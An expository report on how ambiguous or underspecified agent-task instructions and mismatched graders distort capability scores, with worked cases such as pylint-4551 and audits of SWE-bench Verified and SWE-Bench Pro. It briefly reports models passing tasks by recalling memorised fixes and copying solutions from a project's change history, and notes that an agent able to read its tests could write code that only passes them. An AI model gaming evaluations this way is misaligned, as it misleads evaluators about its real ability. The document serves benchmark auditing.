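# Pretesting agent task instructions for ambiguity before measuring model capability

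## Agent tasks, their instructions and the ways instructions go wrong

An agent evaluation tests what an AI system can do when it acts on its own over many steps. A language model receives written instructions and a set of tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. It works in an environment, often a sealed-off computer that already holds the files for the job. When it stops, a grader inspects the result and passes or fails the attempt. Developers compare models by the share of tasks each one passes, and some also use the results to help decide whether a new model is safe to release.

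A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability the task was meant to measure, or because it followed a reasonable reading of the instructions that the grader did not accept. An evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone.

The vocabulary is fairly settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The transcript, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt. A grader scores the attempt and can be code, a second language model working from a rubric (a written list of criteria), or a person. Graders often check the state of the environment and ignore the agent's own account. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, such a grader checks whether the reservation is in the database.

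The task specification is everything that determines what counts as completing the task. It consists of the written instructions, the files and tools supplied, and the grader. The agent works from the first two but usually cannot see the grader, because an agent that could read its tests could write code that does nothing but pass them.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, come from resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader is a set of tests tied to the pull request, the bundle of changes that a human programmer submitted to resolve the issue. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must pass on the agent's version. Others already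 pass and must still pass, to catch changes that break existing features. The person who wrote the issue was asking for a change to the software, and researchers only later paired that request with the programmer's tests to make a test task.

### Four faults

A specification can go wrong in at least four ways.

- An ambiguous instruction is one that competent readers can reasonably understand in more than one way. Example: "sort the records", with a test that accepts only one order.
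- An underspecified instruction omits something that the grader requires and that a reader cannot reasonably infer. Example: a request for a script, with no file path, and tests that look for the script at one particular path.
- A misleading instruction points the reader towards the wrong behaviour. Example: a request to reach a stated score, with a grader that passes only attempts that exceed it.
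- A clear instruction can come with a grader that checks something else. Example: a task whose correct result is 96.124991…, with a grader that rejects 96.12.

The sorting example comes from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, in which Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an AI auditor and ran it on 168 benchmarks. The other three are in Anthropic's guide and come from benchmarks that people were using. The missing path was in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the rounded number was in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The score threshold was in several tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents. On those METR tasks, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal. A misleading instruction can therefore put a more careful model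 below a less careful one, whereas an underspecified instruction leaves every model guessing.

The word "reasonably" matters because no instruction spells everything out, and a programmer who leaves a detail open expects colleagues to look at the neighbouring code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, distinguishes ordinary ambiguity, which a reader can often resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions, from true underspecification. The auditors therefore gave their investigating agents access to the code.

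Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, use a four-point scale to rate how far a task's tests go beyond its specification. A task scores 1 if its tests check what the specification describes almost word for word, and 2 if they add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error. It scores 3 if they accept only one of several valid choices, such as the exact wording of an error message, and 4, the worst score, if they check how the programmer wrote the fix. A task scores at least a 3 if some reasonable fix would fail, even when most developers would have made the choice that passes. That rule is sensible for finding faults but harsh for estimating damage, since an instruction that nineteen in twenty readers take the right way will cause very few failures.

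The same defect can also be classed as a fault in either the instructions or the tests. In sympy-18199, another SWE-bench task, the issue describes one bug, a missing root in a function that solves a type of equation, but the pull request fixed three bugs and its tests cover all three. In February 2026 OpenAI called such tests "wide". By July it had renamed the category "underspecified prompts". Both names fit, because an evaluator could make the task fair by describing the other two bugs or by deleting the tests for them. A longer instruction leaves the grader as strict as before, while a looser test may let wrong solutions through, as Aggarwal and Hu warn.

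### Setting the instruction beside the grader

"Sort the records", a request for a script with no path, and a request to reach a score of 90 all seem clear when read on their own. Such instructions cause problems when a reader could reasonably understand them differently from the scored reading, which is the one interpretation the grader accepts. Ambiguity is harmless if the grader accepts every reasonable reading, as is a missing detail that the grader never checks. Even careful proofreading of the instruction will not reveal a mismatch, because the mismatch also depends on the grader.

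This is why the better definitions of a fair task cover both the instructions and the grading. Aggarwal and Hu imagine several competent developers who each write a correct solution from the specification, without seeing the tests or the original fix, and ask whether all of those solutions would pass. Anthropic says that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes, and should be able to pass the task themselves.

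Some faults in instructions do not affect results until the tests change. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks written from scratch. The instruction asks for a program that accepts entries such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv` and writes its output to the file whose name follows the colon. It does not make clear what should happen when the file name itself contains a colon. The reference solution handles that case and many agents' solutions do not, but no official test covers it, so the agents pass. They would fail if somebody added such a test. Yao and colleagues do add tests, so they needed a rule for attributing some of the resulting failures to the prompt rather than the agent.

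### A worked case: pylint-4551

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program named pyreverse that draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. The task pylint-4551 comes from the GitHub issue *Use Python type hints for UML generation*, whose author had noticed that pyreverse ignores type hints, the annotations that declare what kind of value a variable holds, such as text. The issue contains a short class with an argument written `a: str = None`, a picture of the current diagram, some version numbers, and a request for "something like" `a : String` in the output. An agent receives only that text and the code.

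A programmer could grant this wish in several ways. The new code could go where pyreverse collects a class's attributes or where it writes out the diagram, in an existing function or in a new one with any name at all. The contributor whose fix the maintainers merged moved the logic into reusable functions in a file named `utils.py` and wrote unit tests for them. One of these functions is `get_annotation`. Near the top of the test file stands this line:

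`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the result. If `utils.py` contains no function with that exact name, Python stops with an ImportError while loading the test file. None of the tests in the file runs, so the grader never checks whether pyreverse now reads type hints. An agent can produce the diagram the issue's author wanted and still fail. According to OpenAI, many valid solutions fail this way.

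The issue and the tests each look reasonable alone. The issue was clear enough for a volunteer to understand, and the tests are what a conscientious programmer would write for newly added functions. The fault appears when someone lists everything the tests need and finds that the issue mentions neither `get_annotation` nor `infer_node`. By the definitions above, the instruction is underspecified because the grader requires a name that nobody could be expected to infer. OpenAI classifies the tests as too narrow, which describes the same mismatch as a fault in the tests. Aggarwal and Hu's scale gives a 4 to tests that depend on a new name missing from the specification.

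A repaired instruction would need to give the function's name, what it takes in and what it returns. It would also need to describe the label more fully. The issue's author asked only for something like `a : String`, but the merged fix inspects the default value and marks the attribute as optional in the diagram, so an agent that copied the example faithfully would have drawn a different label.

A pass on this task is also poor evidence of ability. The agent may have guessed the name, or it may have seen it in training, since pylint's code is public.

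The task had already passed a review meant to catch such faults. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released after professional programmers had screened a larger pool. Three of them rated each task on whether the issue was underspecified and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, and OpenAI dropped any task that even one of them rated as seriously faulty on either count. So none of the three can have given pylint-4551 a serious rating. Wang and colleagues' AI auditor later flagged it as a major problem, without access to OpenAI's post about it. A reviewer has to see the issue and the tests together to find the fault, but evidently may still miss it.

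### Human baselines and pretests

Evaluators already give many of these instructions to people, but they do so to measure a human baseline, which is how well people perform on the same tasks that the AI system gets. The people who attempt the tasks are called baseliners. Evaluators use the baseline to interpret a model's score. A model that passes 60% of a set of tasks looks weak if skilled programmers pass 95% and impressive if they pass 30%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses baselines to express a model's ability as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and resources as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Like the agents, they lack the background that an employee picks up from earlier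 conversations and from knowing the code. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both groups, but the threshold tasks still got into its suite.

A pretest is any check of a question or task before the main data collection. The word comes from survey research, where people have worried about misunderstood questions for decades. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in *Cognitive Interviewing*, describe one kind, in which a small number of people answer a draft question and then explain how they got to their answer. The aim is to find out whether respondents understand the question as the researcher intended. To answer, a person has to understand the question, recall the relevant facts, form a judgment and fit it to the response on offer. Whoever wrote the question can't easily check even the first step, because they already know what it means. Suppose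 a researcher asks how many people live in your home. Two mothers in families of four, each with a son away at university, may both find this easy, but one counts him and answers four, while the other leaves him out and answers three. Nothing in the data shows that they understood the question differently. If most such errors are in the same direction, they do not cancel out and the survey's average is biased.

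Writers of agent tasks have the same blind spot. Wang and colleagues argue that the experts who contribute tasks are the least likely to state their assumptions, because they take the context for granted. Survey researchers also use cognitive interviews to test instructions and consent forms, so applying the method to agent tasks is a small step. Checking whether readers understood the intended meaning should be easier for agent tasks, because the scored reading is in the grader, where anyone with access can look it up, while a survey researcher's intended meaning may exist only in the researcher's head. But the instructions are ultimately for a model, which makes testing them harder, since people may not misread them where models do.

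Evaluators need to know which of these faults they can find before scoring begins, by what method and with how much effort. The answer probably differs from fault to fault. Asking a person to explain how they understood "sort the records" may well expose the ambiguity. The same person would not mention `get_annotation` when explaining pylint-4551, because nothing in the issue suggests that name, so someone has to check their finished work against the tests. The grader that rejects 96.12 is discovered when someone submits that answer. All of these checks take skilled people's time, but so does finding the faults late. For its February 2026 audit, eighteen months after the benchmark's release, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks.

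## How ambiguity distorts a capability score

An ambiguous instruction hurts an agent's score only when the agent chooses a different interpretation from the one being scored, in which case it usually fails the task. How much this lowers the overall score depends on how many tasks are ambiguous, how often the agent guesses right, and how capable the agent is. A simple model illustrates how these factors combine. It is not a finding from the literature, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

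Let c be the chance that the agent can do a task once it has the scored reading. This is the ability the evaluator wants to measure. Let u be the share of tasks with ambiguous instructions, and q the chance that the agent picks the scored reading on such a task. Assume for now that a wrong reading always fails. On the clear tasks, which make up 1 − u of the test, the agent passes with chance c. On the ambiguous ones it has to pick the scored reading and then do the work, so it passes with chance cq. The expected score S is therefore

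S = c(1 − u) + cqu = c(1 − u(1 − q))

With c = 0.8, u = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the agent scores 72% instead of 80%. The same formula applies to underspecified instructions, where q is the chance that the agent supplies the missing detail. For a function name like `get_annotation`, that chance is close to zero unless the agent has seen the fix.

### The same faults matter more as models improve

Suppose that 10% of the tasks are ambiguous and the agent always takes the wrong reading (u = 0.1, q = 0). In 1,000 attempts, agents of different ability would get these results:

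| Ability (c) | Passes | Failures from lack of ability | Spurious failures | Spurious share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 450 | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 720 | 200 | 80 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 855 | 50 | 95 | 66% |
| 1.00 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Ambiguity has little effect on a weak agent's score, because the agent would have failed many of the ambiguous tasks anyway. As agents improve, fewer failures come from lack of ability and more come from ambiguity. If ambiguity causes failure on 10% of tasks, an agent capable of doing every task still scores only 90%.

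In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked questions from fifteen older benchmarks, most of which leading models had nearly mastered. On most of the fifteen, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' failures. These were short questions rather than agent tasks, and some had a wrong answer key rather than unclear wording, so the result is better evidence that faulty tasks can lower a capability score than of how much ambiguity lowers scores on agent tasks.

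Vendrow and colleagues found, though, that some of the remaining failures were genuine model errors on very easy questions. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, "it" gets full of ink, and the model has to say whether "it" means the pen or the coffee. Most of the models got this wrong. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about whether failures were genuine or noise when progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

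### False rankings and false gaps

Ambiguity can also make the less capable of two models score higher. Suppose that 30% of the tasks are ambiguous. Model A can do 80% of the tasks but follows the interpretation used for scoring on only 20% of the ambiguous ones. Model B can do 75% of the tasks and follows that interpretation on 70% of the ambiguous ones. A scores 61% and B scores 68%. At these rates, A scores higher only if fewer than about 12% of the tasks are ambiguous.

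Correcting faulty questions has changed benchmark rankings. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, after researchers revised the faulty questions. Leading models score around 95% on GSM8K, so a few questions can move a model many places. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites a similar case from tests of turning questions into database queries, where correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods.

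But rankings can also survive many errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports wrong labels on about 6% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Correcting them left the order of the models unchanged. However, the larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than the smaller ones. On the corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabeled images rose by just 6%. Whether a ranking holds depends on the gap in ability, the number of faulty items and how differently the models respond to them, none of which an evaluator can learn from the scores alone.

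The same arithmetic can create a gap between people and a model of equal ability. Suppose that both can do 80% of the tasks and that 30% of the tasks are ambiguous. The people are allowed to ask the evaluator what an instruction means, so they always get the scored reading (q = 1). The model is not allowed to ask, and it picks the scored reading on 40% of the ambiguous tasks (q = 0.4). The people score 80% and the model scores 66%. In a table of results, this 14-point gap would look like human superiority, although it comes entirely from the rule about asking questions.

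### Why more runs do not help

Adding more tasks makes a score more precise but doesn't remove the bias from ambiguous instructions. On 100 tasks, model A's score of 61% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 70%. On 10,000 tasks of the same kind, the interval shrinks to about 60% to 62%. Neither interval contains A's true ability of 80%, and the narrow one is more misleading because it looks so precise.

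Repeating the same tasks does not remove this distortion. Extra attempts average out luck, which can raise or lower a score, but in this model a misreading can only lower it. An agent that wrongly takes "sort the records" to mean ascending order may well do so again on later runs. If it sometimes picks descending order, its results will be mixed, but this does not show that the instructions are ambiguous, because results on hard tasks with clear instructions are often mixed too.

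*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can produce consistent scores while leaving out much of what it should measure. It also cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Wider use of these statistics would help, but it would not correct for what a benchmark fails to measure.

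Psychologists who design tests call the attribute they want to measure the construct. *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article by Messick, describes two main threats to the interpretation of a score. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick counts "excess reliable variance" among these irrelevant differences. Because this variance is reliable, the same test takers gain or lose every time, so repeating the test doesn't remove it.

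An irrelevant factor can make a test too hard or too easy. A subject test written in difficult prose underestimates what poor readers know, and a reading test overestimates the ability of anyone who already knows the passage. Agent tasks can have both problems. In pylint-4551, the missing function name is an irrelevant difficulty for a model that has never seen the fix, while a model that remembers the fix has an irrelevant advantage.

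Messick warned that people will disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American mathematics teachers included it in a broader construct they named "mathematical power". Similarly, q distorts the score if the evaluator wants to measure whether an agent can program, but belongs in it if they want to measure whether the agent can work from a vague request. The evaluator has to decide which ability the score should measure. One of Messick's suggestions for finding out what a test measures was to ask people to think aloud while they answer it in field trials.

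### The bias from inspecting only failures

Evaluators who remove faulty tasks and recalculate the score tend to look for those tasks among the failures, because a pass raises no suspicion. This biases the corrected score upwards.

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. The evaluator inspects the 40 failures, finds 10 faulty tasks, removes them and reports 60 out of 90, or 67%. Inspecting all 100 tasks would also have removed six faulty tasks that the agent passed, leaving 54 out of 84, or 64%. Removing a pass lowers the percentage as long as some failures remain, so if the evaluator judges each inspected task correctly, any error from inspecting only the failures will be upwards.

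The bias also differs from model to model. If the evaluator removes the ambiguous tasks that models A and B each failed, the formula gives corrected scores of 81% for A and 80% for B, although their true abilities are 80% and 75%. B gains more because it passed more of the ambiguous tasks, and those passes stay in its score. The correction restores the right order, but it shows a gap of one percentage point instead of five.

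There is good evidence that models pass faulty items. Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of faulty questions in GSM8K and three other benchmarks was larger than leading models' error rates, so those models must have got some of the faulty questions "right". They inspected every question that at least one of several models had missed, which catches more faults than inspecting a single model's failures. They still call their count a lower bound, because all the models might read an ambiguous question the same way as the person who wrote the answer key.

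Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, also started from the failures. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. Both estimates assume that every task solved by three or more systems is sound.

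OpenAI's 2026 audit had the same limitation. It examined only the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and left out the other 362. Yet a later model, GPT-5.2, passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and it had probably seen some of the answers in training.

To avoid this bias, an evaluator has to choose which tasks to inspect without looking at the results. The AI auditor that Wang and colleagues built can do this in one of its two modes, where it reads only the task definition and so cannot be influenced by the agents' results. If inspecting every task is impractical, a random sample of the passes is enough. In the example above, an evaluator who checked 20 of the 60 passes and found two on faulty tasks would estimate six in all, and could correct the score accordingly.

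### Item statistics as a warning sign

If a test measures a single ability, a task that weak models pass and strong models fail is worth re-examining. Test designers look for such tasks using the item-total correlation, which measures how closely success on one item (a question or task) goes with the total score. They often exclude the item from the total so that it isn't correlated with itself.

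Truong and colleagues worked out why this correlation should be positive. Researchers usually summarise a model's results as an average score. Suppose that the average contains everything the results can reveal about a model's ability, and that at a given ability success on one item does not affect success on another. Truong and colleagues show that the results must then follow the Rasch model, a standard model in test theory:

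P(pass) = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the test taker's ability, z is the item's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Under this model, test takers with higher ability have a better chance on every item. Success on one item therefore can't be correlated with failure on another, and every item must correlate positively with the total score. A negative correlation means the item is faulty, the assumptions are wrong or there are too few results to tell.

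Truong and colleagues tried this on nine benchmarks, with results from 40 to 91 models on each. Reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious questions per benchmark and found that up to 84% were faulty. One faulty question, from the safety test AIR-Bench, asks for a graphic-novel character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" is slang for a woman, but models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher than models that understood it.

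That question shows up because stronger readers lose marks on it, but many ambiguous tasks would not show up this way. An agent passes an ambiguous task with chance cq, so the correlation turns negative only if q falls enough from weaker to stronger models to outweigh the rise in c. If q is 0.5 for every model, the abler ones still pass more often and the task just looks hard. If every model misreads the instruction, they all fail and there is no correlation to calculate. A task like pylint-4551 could even look like an excellent item if the models that remember the fix are also the strongest.

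*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer models. It arranges six models from weakest to strongest, collects 20 answers from each to every question and fits a curve to each question's pass rates. Questions with a flat curve stand out, and these would include any that every model misreads, although a question too hard for all six would look the same.

Another gap concerns faults that affect only some models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) looks for items that are bad for everyone and sets aside differential item functioning, in which equally able test takers from different groups have different chances of answering the same item correctly. This effect produces the false difference in ability between people and an equally able model. Messick notes that analysts of differential item functioning mainly look for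 irrelevant difficulty that affects one group more than another.

Even a negative correlation does not prove that an item is faulty, because a sound item can have one when the test draws on several abilities. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), a physics test for people, kept some items with low or even negative correlations after its designers discussed every item below 0.15 with experts.

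For agent tasks, the greater obstacle is collecting enough data. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Running that many models takes a lot of computing when each attempt is long, and it means scoring them before the tasks have been checked for ambiguity. Outsiders also need the result of every task, not just the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish these results. Item statistics are therefore better suited to maintaining a widely used benchmark than to checking a new one.

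### Where the formula is too simple

The formula treats c and q as independent, which may well be wrong. An agent that knows a field is probably better both at the work and at guessing what someone in that field would want. Suppose an agent can do half of the ambiguous tasks and picks the scored reading on exactly those. Then c and q both average 0.5 and the formula predicts a pass rate of 25% on ambiguous tasks, but the real rate is 50% and no failure is spurious. If the agent instead picks the scored reading only on the tasks it cannot do, it passes none of the ambiguous tasks. With u = 0.3 and c = 0.5 on the clear tasks as well, the formula gives an overall score of 42.5%, but the true score could be anywhere from 35% to 50%.

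If more capable models are also more likely to read ambiguous instructions as intended, ambiguity would exaggerate the differences between models. If a strong model has c = 0.9 and q = 0.9, a weak one has c = 0.6 and q = 0.3, and 30% of the tasks are ambiguous, they score 87% and 47%. A 30-point gap in ability becomes a 40-point gap in scores. Misleading instructions, like those in METR's score-threshold tasks, can have the opposite effect.

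Ambiguous tasks may also be longer or more open-ended than clear ones, or come from a field where people leave a lot unsaid. Deleting them all would remove spurious failures but could also narrow the test, which is the construct underrepresentation that Messick warned about. Repairing an instruction, when the evaluator can, is safer than deleting the task.

The formula also assumes that an agent fails whenever it misreads a task and passes only when it completes the task correctly, but graders sometimes pass wrong work and fail correct work. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, some graders relied on outdated versions of websites and marked correct actions as wrong, which lowered agents' scores by 28 percentage points.

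Errors from ambiguous instructions and lenient grading can cancel out. Suppose an agent's true ability is 60%, a fifth of the tasks are ambiguous, and the agent chooses the interpretation used for scoring on half of those. With accurate grading, it would score 54%. If the grader also passes 13% of the attempts that should fail, the reported score is 60%, which matches the agent's true ability only by coincidence. An evaluator who then clarifies every instruction but doesn't fix the grader will get 65%, a less accurate estimate than before.

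## What audits of existing benchmarks found

Audits of published benchmarks roughly estimate the share of tasks with some fault, but provide almost no data on q, the chance that an agent picks the scored reading. SWE-bench's faults are the best documented. OpenAI had engineers examine the original tasks in 2024, re-examine some of the approved ones in early 2026, and look at the proposed successor, SWE-Bench Pro, a few months later. Each time they found serious faults in tasks that people were already using to compare models.

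### Screening the original SWE-bench

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers who knew Python to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. To qualify, they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. They did not need to know the software projects beforehand, but they got time to read the code. Three developers rated each task's issue and tests for faults on a scale from 0 to 3, and OpenAI dropped the task if any of them rated the issue or the tests 2 or higher.

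OpenAI had three software developers review each task in a random sample from SWE-bench. At least one of the three considered the issue description seriously underspecified in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1%. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults.

Most tasks with unclear issues also had unfair tests. The two percentages add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI dropped only 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% had both faults, or about four in five of the underspecified tasks. However, at least 22.8% of all tasks had unfair tests even though none of the three developers found a serious problem with the issue. Someone who checked only the instructions would have missed all of these.

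The task scikit-learn-14520 has both faults. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that one of its functions accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it. The user asks whether they are missing something, so an agent has to decide whether this is a bug at all. The maintainers decided to phase out the setting rather than make it work, which would be the obvious fix. Their test passes only if the function gives a warning with the exact wording they chose, including version numbers. They settled on that wording in a discussion the agent cannot see.

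Keeping the most severe of three ratings catches more faults, but it also throws out more good tasks. If three developers each wrongly flagged 10% of the sound tasks, independently of one another, the filter would remove 27% of them. OpenAI says the filter is probably overzealous. The 68.3% is the share of tasks that at least one of three developers flagged, and the share that is actually unfair may be much lower.

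The screening roughly doubled GPT-4o's score. Using the same scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and carries out its actions), GPT-4o passed 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some of that rise could come from easier tasks. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the original tasks, compared with over 90% of the new set.

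OpenAI checked whether pass rates rose on SWE-bench Verified only because it contained more easy tasks, by comparing pass rates within bands of estimated difficulty. If so, agents would do about as well as before within each band, and only the average would rise. That is roughly what happens with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset filtered to be easier. On SWE-bench Verified, pass rates rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which hold most of the tasks. The check is a good one, but the bands are wide, so the rejected tasks may still have been the harder ones in each band. It also can't separate the effects of instruction faults from those of grader faults, because OpenAI removed both at once.

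The two scores give a rough estimate of GPT-4o's pass rate on the tasks OpenAI rejected. Of every 100 original tasks, OpenAI kept about 32, and a pass rate of 33.2% on those gives between ten and eleven passes. The model passed 16 of the 100, so the other five or six passes must have come from the 68 rejected tasks, a pass rate of about 8%. If those tasks were otherwise no harder than the rest, their faults cut the model's chance of passing to about a quarter of what it would have been, which corresponds to a q of 0.24. This estimate combines the effects of unclear issues and unfair tests, and it overstates the damage if the rejected tasks were also harder. Still, many of the rejected tasks were evidently passable.

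### What the screening missed

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had six or more engineers examine each of the 138 approved tasks that o3 often failed, and a second team check every fault they reported. The reviewers confirmed material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require a particular implementation, as in pylint-4551. In another 26, the tests check behaviour not mentioned in the issue, as in sympy-18199. The remaining seven had other problems.

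At least 82 of the 500 approved tasks (16.4%) were faulty. The true number may be higher, because nobody re-examined 362 of the tasks. Even this minimum is well above the 6% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated from a smaller sample in 2025. The faulty tasks also left little room for scores to improve. An agent that solved every sound task but never guessed an unstated requirement would pass at most 418 tasks (83.6%), and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Agents sometimes do guess correctly, so scores could exceed that limit.

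In the 2024 screening, three experts reviewed each task with the tests in front of them. They caught most of the faulty tasks but left enough to spoil the benchmark for strong models. They rejected about 1,160 tasks and approved about 540. If 16.4% of the approved tasks were faulty, they missed at least 88. That is about 7% of all the faulty tasks if every rejection was correct, and about 13% if only half were. Comparing the two reviews is a little unfair to the 2024 developers, because six people will find more to object to than three, and OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard the second time.

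In 75 of the 82 tasks, the tests require something that the issue leaves out, so a programmer who understood every word of the issue could still fail. Few of the tasks seem ambiguous in the everyday sense.

### How a memorised fix supplies the missing detail

GPT-5.2 passed one of the almost impossible tasks, django-14725, which comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's recorded reasoning mentioned that such a parameter may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. The model had evidently seen the release notes in training and learned about the parameter from them.

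To find out how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given each task's description, tests and original fix, and had 15 turns to draw the details out of the other model. One judge model rated how much new information the answers contained, and another checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the issue, for some tasks. Given only one task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

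GPT-5.2 could also recite the fix for a Django issue whose title asks that a login function not query the database when the username is missing. A competent programmer could write that fix from the title alone, so remembering it adds little. Remembering a fix helps much more when the instructions omit details needed to write it. OpenAI reports evidence that models succeed more often on problems they have seen because they already know such details, but it gives no figure for the size of the effect.

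Memorization also distorts comparisons between models and people. If a model passes an underspecified task because it has memorized the fix, a human baseliner who has never seen the fix would fail the same task, and the model would wrongly appear more capable.

### The replacement benchmark

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer programming tasks and seemed less affected by memorisation. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

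An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts. Those tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were judged broken. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task, forming their own view from the instruction, the tests and the original fix before they could see the filter's analysis or any model's attempt. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

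The engineers' labels for the type of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. So even people and agents who agree that a task is unfair often disagree about what is wrong with it, and the engineers tended to give one task several labels. They differed most on tests that are too lenient and pass incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, a gap of about 39 tasks. Much of the difference between 200 and 249 may therefore come from a fault in the tests alone, which raises scores instead of lowering them.

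SWE-Bench Pro also has misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The instruction specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

Yet the best pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is about 587 tasks, more than the number of sound ones. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks if 200 are broken, or at least 105 if 249 are. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. But even if the model passed every task with lenient tests, it must also have passed roughly 26 to 36 with tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed well, remembered the fix, or found it. According to The Decoder, the testing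 firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models copied the solution from a project's change history.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that model developers knew about the memorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic both included footnotes about it next to their SWE-Bench Pro scores when they released GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra also objects that OpenAI published the result of the July audit but not the label for each task, so outsiders cannot recalculate a score without the broken tasks or check whether they agree with the verdicts. This complaint seems reasonable because OpenAI had released all of the developers' ratings in 2024. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset.

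OpenAI blames the faults on using issues and tests that programmers wrote for each other. It now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models. That should help, but tasks written from scratch can be unclear too, as the colon in DeepSWE's file names shows.

### Seven tasks and a time horizon

In a benchmark that reports a percentage, one faulty task out of 500 can change the score by at most 0.2 points. METR's headline measure, the 50% time horizon, is more sensitive to faulty tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time a human expert needs for each task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

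A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task that an agent always fails may be too hard for it, or may be broken.

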